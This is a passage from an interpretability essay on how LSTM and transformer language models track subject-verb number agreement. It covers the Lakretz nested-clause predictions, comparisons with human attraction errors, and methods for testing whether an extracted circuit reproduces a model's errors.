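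The method may miss neurons that respond to the attractor, because the sentences in a pair differ only in the number of the head noun. For example, a neuron that detects a plural attractor and pushes the model towards "are" would be equally active in "The key to the cabinets" and "The keys to the cabinets". Swapping its activity between them would change nothing, so its score would be zero. The version of RelP that Yao and colleagues used needs only one sentence at a time, but it could also miss this neuron. The neuron's score would be negative when "is" is correct and positive when "are" is correct, and these scores tend to cancel in a balanced set of sentences.

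Average effects of ablation can hide the attractor's influence in the same way. Yao and colleagues report that no single head's attention to the last position, which is the attractor itself, accounted for more than 2.5% of the average gap. But a plural attractor should shrink the gap after singular subjects and widen it after plural ones, so removing its influence could make a large difference in SP while leaving the average unchanged.

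A second search could fill this gap by using pairs that differ only in the attractor, such as "The guard near the doctor" and "The guard near the doctors". Components that score highly in both searches would carry the number of both nouns. Any that score highly only in the second would be missing from a circuit built like the one in pythia-1b, and the model's errors may depend on them.

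## A recurrent network whose circuit predicted errors

The studies of transformer circuits mostly explain how models get agreement right. For an older kind of network, the LSTM (long short-term memory), researchers have also used a circuit to predict errors. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) found the units that carry a subject's number to a distant verb. A follow-up study predicted which sentences such a network would get wrong, then tested both the network and people on them.

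### How an LSTM stores a noun's number

An LSTM can't look back at earlier words, so whatever it needs at the verb has to survive inside its units. Each unit holds a cell value, C, which changes with every word:

C_t = f_t × C_{t−1} + i_t × C̃_t

C̃_t is the new content computed at the current word, with a value between −1 and 1. The two multipliers, called gates, lie between 0 and 1. The forget gate, f_t, sets how much of the old value remains, and the input gate, i_t, sets how much new content enters. A third gate controls how much of the cell value reaches the rest of the network.

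Here is an idealised unit that stores singular as −1 and plural as +1 while the network reads "The boy near the cars":

| Word | Forget gate | Input gate | New content | Cell value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boy | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| near | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| cars | 1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |

The closed input gate at "cars" protects the subject's number. If it were half open, the cell value would drift to −0.5.

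### Two units out of 1,300

Lakretz and colleagues studied a network that Gulordava and colleagues (2018) had trained to predict the next word of English Wikipedia text. Lakretz and colleagues set the activity of each of its 1,300 units, arranged in two layers, to zero in turn and measured how often the network still gave the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one. The table gives accuracy for sentences such as "The boy near the car greets the guy", with 600 sentences per condition. A dash means accuracy fell by less than 10%.

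| Condition | Intact network | Without unit 988 | Without unit 776 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS | 99.2% | – | – |
| SP | 87.2% | 54.2% | – |
| PS | 92.0% | – | 48.0% |
| PP | 99.0% | – | 78.3% |

Removing unit 988 hurt accuracy only after singular subjects, and removing unit 776 hurt it only after plural ones. Removing any other single unit did not consistently bring accuracy down to about chance when the nouns differed in number. Removing either 988 or 776 made little difference when the verb came directly after its subject, or when only one or two adverbs separated them.

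Both units behave much like the idealised one, and a third unit, number 1150, helps control their gates. Its activity stays positive from the subject to the verb and then drops sharply. While it is positive, its connections push the number units' forget gates towards 1 and their input gates towards 0. This keeps new nouns from changing the stored number before the verb arrives.

The network also has short-range units, which hold the number of the latest noun. Lakretz and colleagues tested whether number was stored anywhere besides units 776 and 988 by training a simple classifier to predict the subject's number from the rest of the network. The classifier was correct for a few words after the subject, but at the attractor it began to give the attractor's number. They identified ten short-range units, and ablating all ten lowered accuracy on sentences without an attractor more than ablating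 random sets of ten did.

This division of labour may explain ordinary attraction errors. The long-range units almost always held the correct number, even in sentences where the network chose the wrong verb. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that the short-range units interfere, but left this for future work. If they are right, a circuit containing only units 776, 988 and 1150 would choose the correct verb in many sentences that the full network gets wrong. Such a circuit would explain how the network keeps track of number over long distances, but not why it makes errors.

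### Deriving a failure from the mechanism

The more ambitious prediction concerns sentences with one clause inside another, such as "The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters". The outer verb, "knows", agrees with "boy", and the inner verb, "watches", agrees with "farmer". The mechanism should handle the sentence as follows:

1. At "boy", the long-range store takes in a singular and closes.
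2. At "farmer", it is still closed, because the outer verb hasn't arrived. Only the short-range units register the number of "farmer".
3. At "fathers", the short-range units switch to plural.
4. At the inner verb, the long-range store holds the number of "boy" and the short-range units hold that of "fathers". Nothing reliably holds the number of "farmer".
5. At the outer verb, the store still holds the number of "boy", so the network should choose correctly.

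In this sentence "boy" and "farmer" are both singular, so the store happens to supply the right number for the inner verb. The failure should appear when the two subjects differ in number. The table labels give the number of the outer subject, the inner subject and the attractor, in that order.

| Condition | Beginning of the sentence | Long-range store | Short-range units | Correct inner verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
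| SSP | The boy that the farmer near the fathers | singular | plural | watches |
| SPP | The boy that the farmers near the fathers | singular | plural | watch |
| SPS | The boy that the farmers near the father | singular | singular | watch |
| PSP | The boys that the farmer near the fathers | plural | plural | watches |

In SPS and PSP, both sources give the number of the wrong noun, so the network should do worse than chance.

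The English network has separate singular and plural units, but it doesn't store "boy" in one and "farmers" in the other, because unit 1150 closes the input gates of both and the two number units inhibit each other. *What Limits Our Capacity to Process Nested Long-Range Dependencies in Sentence Comprehension?* derives the limit from these specialised roles of the syntax and number units, so the number of units alone doesn't determine how many nouns the network can track.

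The prediction also requires that the two dependencies overlap and that the inner one is long. Without "near the fathers", the short-range units would still hold the number of "farmer" at the inner verb. In "The boy says that the farmer near the fathers watches", the first verb comes before the second subject, so the store is free to hold the number of "farmer".

### The network's errors on four sentence types

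Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, tested the prediction in Italian, partly because Gulordava and colleagues' Italian network handled nested sentences better than the English one. They first trained 19 more networks from different random starting weights to check that the mechanism was not peculiar to one network. On average, ablating the two most important units was enough to reduce accuracy in the PS condition to chance. In 19 of the 20 networks, the most important unit stored the subject's number and shielded it from the attractor. In the original network, this is unit 815, which stores plural as positive values and singular as negative values.

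They then wrote 4,096 sentences of each of four types. The table shows the results for the second subject's verb when the two subjects differ in number. In the nested types, that verb is the inner one.

| Type | English translation | Prediction | Network's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-Successive | The son says that the boy loves | good | almost no errors |
| Long-Successive | The son says that the friend next to the boy knows | good | almost no errors |
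| Short-Nested | The son that the boy observes avoids | none | many errors, but better than chance |
| Long-Nested | The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids | poor | worse than chance |

Accuracy on the outer verb ("avoids") stayed above chance in both nested types, although that verb is farther from its subject than the inner verb is. Unit 815 also behaved as expected. In successive sentences, its activity returned to about zero after "says" and then encoded the number of the second subject. In nested sentences, it kept encoding the outer subject's number past the inner verb. The second most important unit also encoded the outer subject's number, though less reliably, so it wasn't available to store the inner subject's number.

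### The experiment with Italian speakers

If people also carry number in a small specialised store, they should have similar trouble. Lakretz and colleagues derived two predictions for sentences whose subjects differ in number:

- People should make more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one in Long-Nested sentences.
- They should make more errors on the inner verb when a phrase such as "next to the fathers" separates it from its subject.

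The first is more surprising because the outer verb is always farther from its subject. If distance alone caused errors, the outer verb would be harder than the inner one.

The participants were 61 native speakers, all psychology students. Each read 540 sentences over two sessions: 180 acceptable ones, 180 with a verb in the wrong number, and 180 fillers, many of which had other faults. The words appeared one every half second. Participants pressed a key as soon as they noticed a fault, then labelled the whole sentence correct or incorrect and were told whether they were right. Each session began with 40 practice sentences.

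An error here means failing to notice a verb that disagrees with its subject, as in the Italian for "the brother that the student welcome loves the farmers". Lakretz and colleagues didn't use false alarms on acceptable sentences to measure agreement errors, because they couldn't tell which verb the participant had objected to. Their main analyses cover only conditions with a plural attractor, where they expected more errors.

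| Comparison | Network | People |
|---|---|---|
| Successive sentences | almost no errors | few errors |
| Nested sentences, subjects that differ in number | more errors on both verbs | more errors on both verbs |
| Effect of differing subjects on the inner verb against the outer verb | larger on the inner verb | larger on the inner verb (p = 0.02 in Short-Nested, 0.008 in Long-Nested) |
| Effect of differing subjects on the inner verb, long against short | larger when long (p < 0.001) | no significant difference |
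| Inner verb in Long-Nested, subjects that differ | worse than chance | better than chance (p = 0.028) |

The results support the first prediction but not the second, although people made somewhat more errors on the longer inner dependency. The network and people differ most in the last row, where the network usually gave the inner verb the outer subject's number, while people still did slightly better than guessing.

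### How far the match supports a shared mechanism

This is strong evidence for the mechanism in the network. Lakretz and colleagues identified it in sentences with a single clause, then used it to predict that accuracy on the inner verb would fall below chance in a different structure. If the network simply had difficulty with complex sentences, we wouldn't expect it to still handle the outer verb, which is farther from its subject.

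The evidence that the store causes the failure at the inner verb is indirect. The units' activity was recorded in nested sentences, but the reported ablations used sentences with one subject and one verb. A direct test would reverse the value in unit 815 just before the inner verb, without changing the words. If the store causes the failure, the network's preferred verb should also change.

The evidence about people is much weaker. *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing* (2021) discusses the experiment and suggests that people may also use a sparse mechanism, since they too found inner verbs harder, but it notes that the effect was weaker in people than in networks. Other theories can explain the same result. In Lewis and Vasishth's retrieval theory, for example, an inner verb requires an extra search of memory, and simulations predict longer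 processing times at that verb. Lakretz and colleagues point out that processing times don't translate directly into error rates, so nobody yet knows whether that theory would predict the human errors better.

Percolation explains these results less well. It has its usual trouble with attractors outside the subject phrase. It also predicts less interference from such a distant noun, but people made more errors on inner verbs than in earlier Italian experiments with attractors in prepositional phrases.

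The failed prediction counts against a single store in people, but not decisively, because a non-significant difference may still be real but small. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that people may keep track of two long dependencies where the network manages one, in which case people should fail at three. People and the network would then differ in capacity rather than in kind. This suggestion also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, unless someone tests sentences with three such dependencies.

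Comparisons with chance are also less exact for people than for the network. The network chooses between two verbs, so chance is 50%, but for people chance depends on response bias. A participant who tends to answer "correct" when unsure will miss more than half of the wrong verbs they guess on.

The networks also differed from people in their number asymmetry. All 20 Italian networks did better in SP than in PS, because they defaulted to the singular when the long-range signal was weak. People show the opposite pattern in both Italian and English, with more attraction from plural attractors. The English LSTM did worse in SP, as people do, but Lakretz and colleagues (2019) attributed this to plural verb forms being more common in English text. The networks' asymmetry may therefore depend on the language's verb forms rather than on how the networks store number.

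### The same sentences in transformers

The detailed follow-up study took about four years, and by the end many researchers in the field would have considered the LSTM obsolete, according to *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing*. *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2022) therefore tested the nested sentences on eight transformers, including four sizes of GPT-2.

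On "The keys that the man holds are", the English models almost always chose the right inner verb ("holds"). When the sentence had three more words, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are", they did worse than chance on the inner verb in at least one condition. GPT-2 did so on PSP (plural, singular, plural, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets"). The two RoBERTa models, which see the words on both sides of the verb, did so on both PSP and SPS. GPT-2 models of all sizes still did better than chance on the outer verb. Two Italian transformers did so badly even on the shorter sentences that Lakretz and colleagues considered them undertrained.

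The resemblance to the LSTM is striking, but a transformer has no gated cell that one noun can fill, and quite a different computation could produce the same failure. Suppose a model adds 4 bits in favour of the inner subject's number, 2 bits in favour of each other noun's number, and 1 bit in favour of the more common verb form, "hold". The agreement gaps at the inner verb would be:

| Condition | Calculation | Agreement gap |
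|---|---|---|
| PS (The keys that the man) | 4 − 2 − 1 | +1 |
| SPS (The key that the men near the cabinet) | 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 | +1 |
| PSP (The keys that the man near the cabinets) | 4 − 2 − 2 − 1 | −1 |

This model has no limit on how many nouns it can store, and it would choose the right inner verb in every condition except PSP. Lakretz and colleagues leave open whether transformers use a strategy like the LSTM's. Marks and colleagues have since found that the circuit for a verb inside a short relative clause resembles the one for simple sentences, but their example has no attractor between the inner subject and its verb.

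### Instructions and practice

The psychologist and AI researcher Andrew Lampinen objected that these comparisons were unfair to the models. The Italian speakers had instructions, practice sentences and feedback on every answer, while the models received only the beginning of a sentence. Lampinen therefore put a few complete example sentences before each test item and tested two versions of the language model Chinchilla, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters.

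According to the summary in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, the smaller model, given two examples, did at least as well as people and surpassed them on the more complex nested sentences. The larger model surpassed them on almost all of the nested structures. Both models improved significantly with eight examples. Size alone was apparently not enough, because, as Millière (2024) points out in *Language Models as Models of Language*, GPT-3 had failed in the same condition despite being far larger than GPT-2.

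Lampinen also reanalysed the Italian data and, according to Millière, found that people seemed to perform near chance the first few times they met the difficult structures, even after the practice sentences. This weakens the main contrast between people and the LSTM, because people's average on the hardest inner verbs was only slightly better than chance, and some of that advantage may have come from practice during the experiment.

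The objection is convincing as a point about ability. A model that chooses the right verb after two examples must be able to work out which noun is the subject, so its failure on a bare sentence doesn't show that transformers can't process nested clauses. The bare-sentence errors still matter because they are part of the model's behavior, and a circuit found on bare sentences should explain them. Different components may matter when the prompt includes examples.

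The fairer prompt for comparing a model with people depends on the human task. Examples in the prompt are a reasonable counterpart to the practice and feedback in the Italian experiment. But Bock and Miller's speakers only repeated and completed sentences, and nobody corrected their verbs, so a prompt full of correct agreement would give a model help that those speakers didn't have.

### Later results on nested clauses

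More recent studies have mostly tested deeper nesting. *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs* (Hardt, 2025) compared four language models on sentences with clauses nested inside one another. GPT-4 was highly accurate even with three or four levels, whereas people have great difficulty with more than one. The other three models were much less accurate than GPT-4. If people's errors come from limited memory, as Hardt assumes, a model without that limit may have learned the same grammar and make far fewer mistakes.

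*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) reports less favourable results from a new test with 360 nested sentences, up to six levels deep, and 9,720 questions about who did what. At every depth, the test pairs plausible sentences with implausible ones of identical structure. All six models became less accurate as the depth increased, and the advantage of plausible sentences generally grew. This suggests that the models relied more on what usually happens when the structure became hard to follow. Models that write out their reasoning did better, but they still sometimes chose the plausible answer over the one the grammar required.

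The two studies used different models and tasks, so they don't directly conflict. Answering a question about a sentence requires more than choosing a verb's number. On agreement itself, the transformers that von der Malsburg and Padó tested also preferred the correct inner verb, on average, in short nested clauses. The test sentences had no phrase between the inner subject and its verb, so they didn't cover the condition in which GPT-2 failed.

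## Testing whether a circuit reproduces the model's errors

Lakretz and colleagues understood the LSTM's mechanism well enough to say in advance which verbs the network would get wrong. There seems to be no published study that does the same for a transformer by running its agreement circuit alone on the conditions psycholinguists use, although recent work is easy to miss. The methods for such a test already exist. It would have five steps:

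1. Choose the conditions and write down the predictions.
2. Find the circuit using one set of sentences.
3. Run the circuit alone on new sentences from every condition.
4. Compare its errors with the full model's, first by condition and then sentence by sentence.
5. Ablate parts of the circuit and check whether the errors change as predicted.

### Choosing the conditions and predictions

The test needs at least the four combinations of singular and plural subject and attractor (SS, SP, PS and PP). Von der Malsburg and Padó argue that an account of attraction has to explain the whole pattern, including the conditions where people show none. A circuit has to reproduce the model's pattern, so researchers should first measure the full model's errors in each condition. If the model does no worse in SP than in SS, there is no attraction for the circuit to reproduce.

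Researchers make many choices while building a circuit, and some of those choices will produce the hoped-for errors by chance. Writing down the criteria for success beforehand guards against this. For example, a researcher could require the circuit to show at least half of the model's attraction in SP.

The sentences for the final test should contain nouns that the researchers didn't use to find the circuit. There should also be enough sentences to measure the error rate precisely. If the true error rate is 12%, the standard error of the estimate is about 3 percentage points with 100 sentences and about 1 point with 1,000.

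### Sentence pairs that differ in the attractor

Most circuit searches vary only the head noun's number, so they can miss components that respond to the attractor. A search for the causes of attraction also needs pairs that differ in the attractor:

| What differs | Pairs of conditions | Correct verb | What a swap can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head noun | SS and PS; SP and PP | changes | how the model finds the right verb |
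| Attractor | SS and SP; PS and PP | stays the same | how the attractor weakens that preference |

For the attractor pairs, a natural score is the share of the attraction effect that a swap removes. If G is the agreement gap, and the component's activity in the SP sentence comes from the SS sentence, then:

share removed = (G_patched − G_SP) / (G_SS − G_SP)

If the gap is 5 bits in SS and 2 bits in SP, a swap that raises the SP gap to 3.5 bits removes half the attraction. Researchers should score the two attractor pairs separately because the effects in SP and PP can cancel in an average.

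### What plural detectors would predict

The ten subject neurons that Yao and colleagues found in pythia-1b are plural detectors. Even if they also respond to plural attractors, we would need a further assumption to predict an asymmetry in the agreement gap like the human number asymmetry.

Suppose a model's log-odds favour "is" over "are" by 5 bits when it detects no plural noun. A plural head noun adds 10 bits in favour of "are", and a plural attractor adds 3. In the first version of this invented model, the two amounts add up. In the second, their total is capped at 10 bits, so a plural attractor adds nothing once the head noun is plural. The error rate is the wrong verb's probability divided by the combined probability of "is" and "are".

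| Condition | Gap, simple addition | Errors | Gap, saturating signal | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS | 5 bits | 3% | 5 bits | 3% |
| SP | 2 bits | 20% | 2 bits | 20% |
| PS | 5 bits | 3% | 5 bits | 3% |
| PP | 8 bits | 0.4% | 5 bits | 3% |

Both versions give a larger attraction effect on errors in SP than in PS, but only the saturating version gives an asymmetry in the gap itself.

The average gaps in von der Malsburg and Padó's sentences with prepositional phrases look more like the saturating version, but they come from other models, so they are only weak evidence about pythia-1b. The saturation could come from the two readout neurons that Yao and colleagues found to be active after singular subjects. If a plural head noun has already switched them off, a plural attractor can't reduce their activity any further.

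A researcher can test this hypothesis by setting the plural detectors at the attractor in an SS sentence to the values they have in SP. If these neurons cause the whole effect, the gap should fall from 5 bits to 2. The same change in a PS sentence should raise the gap from 5 bits to 8 if the signals add, and leave it at 5 if they saturate. If neither intervention has any effect, the detectors at the attractor don't cause the errors.

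The hypothesis also predicts that the 18-neuron circuit will show little attraction when it runs alone, because its ten plural detectors are included only at the head noun. The circuit could still show attraction if its attention head also picks up the attractor's number.

### Running the circuit alone

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues calculate faithfulness, the share of the model's behaviour that remains when the circuit runs alone, as:

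faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is a measure of behaviour, such as the average agreement gap. M is the full model, C is the circuit running alone, and ∅ is the model with every component replaced by its average. A circuit scores 1, or 100%, if it behaves like the full model, and 0 if it does no better than ∅.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also apply the same formula to everything except the circuit, and call the result completeness. A score near 0 is good, because it means the rest of the model explains little of the behaviour. For attraction, the useful version of this check is to ablate the circuit and see whether changing "cabinet" to "cabinets" still shifts the model's prediction towards "are".

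An average gap can hide a complete failure to reproduce attraction. In this invented example, the ablated model prefers "is" by 1 bit after every beginning:

| Condition | Full model's gap | Everything ablated | Circuit's gap | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS | 6 | +1 | 5 | 80% |
| SP | 2 | +1 | 5 | 400% |
| PS | 5 | −1 | 5 | 100% |
| PP | 7 | −1 | 5 | 75% |
| Average gap | 5 | 0 | 5 | 100% |

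The circuit shows no attraction, but its average gap gives it a perfect score. Averaging the four percentages instead would give 164%, mainly because the denominator in SP is only 1 bit.

This sensitivity to the calculation also appears in real circuits. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) re-examined a well-known GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The original researchers had reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the model's preference for the correct name. Averaging the percentages for individual sentences, instead of computing one percentage from the averages, gave a substantially higher score.

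The score also rose when Miller and colleagues ablated the connections between components instead of whole components, and fell when they ablated at every word position. It differed depending on the order in which a sentence named the two people. Scores varied widely between individual sentences, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit therefore matched the model on average but not on many single sentences, which is a serious problem for a study of errors.

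### What the rest of the model still knows

The value that replaces each ablated component matters even more for attraction, because an average over sentences, or the component's activity on another sentence, preserves whatever the sentences share.

Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny transformer whose algorithm they knew exactly. One of its connections carries only the positions of the words, which are the same for every input. The connection counts as part of the circuit if it is tested by setting it to zero, which destroys that information, but not if its activity is replaced with activity from another input, which changes nothing. Three automatic search methods had seemed to make mistakes on this transformer and another one, but all three recovered the circuits perfectly once the researchers defined the correct circuit using the same type of replacement as the search.

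In pairs that differ only in the head noun, the attractor's number is like those word positions. Suppose a researcher runs a circuit alone on "The key to the cabinets". The rest of the model then carries different information depending on the replacement:

| Source of the replacement activity | Number of "key" outside the circuit | Number of "cabinets" outside the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinets | plural | plural |
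| The key to the cabinet | singular | singular |
| The keys to the cabinet | plural | singular |
| Average over all four conditions | removed | removed |
| Zero | removed | removed, along with much else |

With the first replacement, components outside the circuit can still push the model towards "are" because "cabinets" is plural. The circuit might then seem to reproduce errors that it doesn't cause. The average over all four conditions avoids this if each condition contributes equally.

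An average may be a value that a neuron never has in normal use, for example if the neuron is either on or off. If the circuit fails with this replacement, the unnatural state of the rest of the model may be the cause. To check this, researchers can instead use activity from individual sentences, drawn equally from all four conditions, and average the resulting gaps. Each component then has a value that occurs in practice, and the influence of the other nouns should roughly cancel out.

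Researchers also have to decide how much of the model to ablate. Yao and colleagues compared their circuit only with the layers it belongs to, which don't include the early layers at the attractor. Ablating only the unused neurons in the circuit's layers would leave the model's early processing of the attractor intact, so any attraction could come from outside the circuit.

### Comparing error profiles

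The next step is to compare the circuit's error rate with the model's in each condition. Suppose a model makes errors on 1% of SS sentences, 12% of SP, 4% of PS and 1% of PP. The table compares these rates with those of three circuits. All the numbers are invented.

| | SS | SP | PS | PP | Average | Attraction in SP | Attraction in PS | Distance from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
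| Full model | 1% | 12% | 4% | 1% | 4.5% | 11 points | 3 points | |
| Circuit A | 1% | 12% | 4% | 1% | 4.5% | 11 points | 3 points | 0 |
| Circuit B | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 0 | 0 | 4.5 points |
| Circuit C | 5% | 16% | 8% | 5% | 8.5% | 11 points | 3 points | 4 points |

The last column is the root-mean-square distance, which summarises the differences between two profiles:

distance = √( (1/4) × Σ (circuit's error rate − model's error rate)² )

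For circuit B, the differences are 3.5, −7.5, 0.5 and 3.5 points. The mean of their squares is 20.25, so the root-mean-square difference is 4.5 points. Circuit B has the same average error rate as the model but no attraction effect.

Circuit C is almost as far from the model as circuit B, but it reproduces both attraction effects exactly. Its only fault is that its error rate is 4 points higher in every condition, which could happen if the researchers had removed components that help with agreement in general. Reporting the attraction effects alongside the distance distinguishes this failure from circuit B's, which the distance alone can't do.

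Extra errors like circuit C's are likely in practice. Makou and colleagues found agreement circuits that kept, on average, between 89.5% and 93.8% of the full model's accuracy. If a model is right on 95% of sentences and its circuit keeps 92% of that accuracy, the circuit is right on 87.4% and wrong on 12.6%. The model is wrong on only 5%, so on at least 7.6% of sentences the circuit makes an error that the model doesn't.

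### Comparing individual errors

Even circuit A might not explain the model's errors, because it could get different sentences wrong. The model and circuit A each make 120 errors on 1,000 SP sentences. If these errors were unrelated, both would get about 14 of the same sentences wrong by chance (12% of 120). An overlap of 100 would be strong evidence that the circuit contains what makes those sentences difficult.

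A circuit that reproduces the model's errors should share more errors with the model than expected by chance. This comparison is much more informative than the percentage of sentences on which both are right or both are wrong. If each got 12% of sentences wrong and their errors were unrelated, that percentage would still be about 79%, because both are usually right.

Researchers can also correlate the circuit's agreement gap with the model's across sentences. This uses every sentence, including those where neither the circuit nor the model makes an error, so it works even when errors are rare. They should calculate the correlation within each condition, because otherwise a circuit that merely has smaller gaps in SP than in SS would get a high correlation without predicting which SP sentences are hard.

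### Different circuits from the same model

The same model and task can also yield many different circuits, which complicates the test. Makou and colleagues studied this mainly with a copying task. The model sees five words, followed by a target word and ten other words. The first five words then appear again, and the model has to predict the target. They used five sets of words, four from different frequency bands and one mixed. For each of five Pythia models, they ran the ACDC search three times on each set with freshly sampled words, which gave 75 circuits.

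The circuits differed a great deal. In the largest model, Pythia-1.4b, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits for the same set of words. Yet a circuit from one run was almost exactly as accurate on another run's test sentences as on its own. Circuits for rare and common words also differed, but connections that appeared in only one set's circuit improved accuracy on the other sets by 81% to 97% as much as on their own. Makou and colleagues conclude that such differences in structure are not evidence that a model uses different mechanisms.

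They also compared two ways of running a circuit. An edge-level test keeps only the connections the search selected. A source-level test keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected connection. For the connections shared by all five circuits in Pythia-1.4b, accuracy was 97% in the source-level test and 12% in the edge-level test. A source-level test could therefore attribute errors to an agreement circuit when they arise through connections outside it.

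Makou and colleagues checked whether these methods can detect different mechanisms when they exist. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determined whether the model had to copy the answer from the prompt or recall it from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, ablating the attention heads disrupted copying but not recall, and ablating the MLPs did the reverse.

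The researchers set their criteria before running the circuit search on these six models, and all six met them. Connections that only one rule's circuit used gave no benefit on the other rule. Circuits from repeated searches for the same rule were interchangeable and shared 79% of their connections, while circuits for different rules shared 21%. The methods can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they differ this clearly, but two routes for agreement within a pretrained model might overlap much more.

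### The agreement replication

Makou and colleagues repeated the core of the study on subject-verb agreement, using sentence beginnings such as "The curtains near the scaffold". They again found 75 circuits, using nouns of different frequencies. The circuits differed in structure, but connections found in only one frequency band's circuit helped 94% to 99% as much on the other bands as on their own. Connections that appeared in at least three of the five circuits recovered nearly all of a circuit's accuracy.

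The results for these circuits don't yet answer the question about attraction. The two nouns in each test sentence always differed in number, so every sentence was SP or PS and there were no SS or PP controls. The reported accuracies also combine SP and PS. Each sentence's partner differed from it only in the head noun, so the parts of the model outside the circuit still carried the attractor's number.

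The choice of replacement activity affects the results. Giving only the selected connections the partner's activity reduced accuracy to 0.89% or less. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model was following the partner's number. Setting everything outside the circuit to zero instead reduced the circuit's accuracy to between 33% and 51%, no better than guessing. Circuits that do well when the rest of the model holds the partner's activity may therefore fail with a replacement that also removes the attractor's number. Researchers who plan to test a circuit with such a replacement should also use it when searching for the circuit.

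ACDC also keeps or removes each connection at all word positions at once, so it can't keep a connection at the head noun and remove it at the attractor. The resulting circuit may include part of the attractor's route without showing that it does. Circuits that specify positions, like the one in pythia-1b, are easier to interpret in this respect.

Equal accuracy doesn't show that two circuits make the same errors, either. In the copying task, excluding the smallest model, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of examples. But average accuracy in those models was 88% to 96%, and two circuits that accurate would match on about 79% to 93% of examples even if their errors were unrelated. So the circuits may be interchangeable in how they get the answer right and still fail on different examples.

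Researchers should run the search several times and compare the circuits' errors with one another as well as with the model's. If an error appears in only one of five circuits, it probably comes from the search. They can also find circuits separately for SP and PS, then test each on both conditions. A circuit that reproduces only the errors of its own condition would be better evidence for separate causes than a difference in structure between the two circuits.

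### Ablating the suspected cause

The final step is to remove the part of the network that seems to cause the errors. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied a similar problem in computer code, where models sometimes write the wrong number of closing parentheses. They tested seven models with up to 7 billion parameters on lines that needed one to four closing parentheses. All the models were perfect with one or two, but most did badly with three or four, and the GPT-2 models never got four right.

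For each attention head and neuron that contributes directly to the model's output, Rai and colleagues checked whether its contribution favoured the correct number of parentheses over the other three options. Most components were reliable for at most one of the four numbers. But one attention head in CodeLlama-7b was almost 100% accurate on all four, while the full model averaged 96%. The researchers concluded that models fail when many unreliable components outweigh the few reliable ones.

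A circuit containing only that head would leave out the cause of the model's errors, and so would an agreement circuit built only from components that support the correct verb.

Rai and colleagues then multiplied the outputs of the more reliable components by a constant greater than one. In some models, this raised accuracy from 0% to around 100%. This shows that the models already contained useful information that had too little effect on their output. It is weaker evidence that the unreliable components caused the errors, because strengthening the right answer enough can correct an error whatever its cause. A more direct test would be to remove the unreliable components.

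The same caution applies to agreement. Ablating the five neurons in pythia-1b that favour the wrong verb raises the average gap, so it would probably fix some SP errors even if these neurons have nothing to do with attractors. The table compares two ablations, starting from the gaps used earlier:

| | SS gap | SS errors | SP gap | SP errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ablation | 5 bits | 3% | 2 bits | 20% |
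| Ablation that helps the correct verb everywhere | 7 bits | 0.8% | 4 bits | 6% |
| Ablation that removes the attractor's influence | 5 bits | 3% | 5 bits | 3% |

Both ablations reduce errors far more in SP than in SS, but the first leaves the attraction effect at 3 bits, while the second removes it. This is visible only in the gaps, so researchers should predict in advance that the difference between the SS and SP gaps will shrink, not just that SP errors will fall.

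Researchers should run each ablation on the circuit alone and on the full model. If an ablation removes attraction from the circuit but not from the model, either the attractor's number also affects the verb through components outside the circuit, or other components compensate for the loss. Researchers should also choose which components to ablate using one set of sentences and test the ablation on another. If they choose the components that push the model most strongly towards the wrong verb in 50 particular errors, removing those components will fix many of the 50 errors simply because the same errors were used to choose them.

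## What a match or a mismatch shows

Ablating the suspected cause tests whether a circuit explains a model's errors. This test doesn't depend on how people behave. Comparing the model's errors with human errors is a separate step, and its results are easy to misinterpret.

### Three comparisons

Suppose people, a model and its circuit all complete the same SP sentences. The table gives four possible results, using invented error rates.

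| People | Model | Circuit | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 14% | 14% | the circuit may explain the model's errors, and the model resembles people |
| 14% | 3% | 3% | the circuit may be right, but the model is unlike people |
| 14% | 3% | 14% | the circuit is wrong about this model |
| 14% | 14% | 3% | the circuit leaves out the cause of the errors |

Comparing the circuit with the model tests the circuit, and comparing the model with people tests how humanlike the model is. Comparing the circuit with people tests neither. In the third row, for example, the circuit matches the human rate exactly but makes errors that the model doesn't make.

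Comparing the circuit's errors with people's is informative only if the circuit reproduces the model's errors. Even then, it adds little to comparing the model with people, because the circuit resembles people about as closely as the model does. But if the circuit, the model and people all show the same pattern of errors, then a fairly small computation is enough to produce that pattern, and psycholinguists could test whether people use something similar.

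### Whether human errors are ground truth

In machine learning, ground truth is the correct answer against which researchers check a method. For a circuit, that answer is the computation the model's weights perform. Human errors come from a different system, so even well-documented ones can't be the ground truth for a model's mechanism.

Human agreement errors can still be useful evidence. Bock and Miller published their results in 1991, long before anyone looked for circuits in transformers, so they could not have designed their experiments to suit a particular circuit. Matched controls separate attraction from general carelessness. Psycholinguists also chose many of the contrasts because theories disagreed about them. Ordinary text is less useful for this purpose. It consists mostly of simple sentences, while theories often differ most about rare ones (Huang, Arehalli and colleagues, 2024,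 *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation*).

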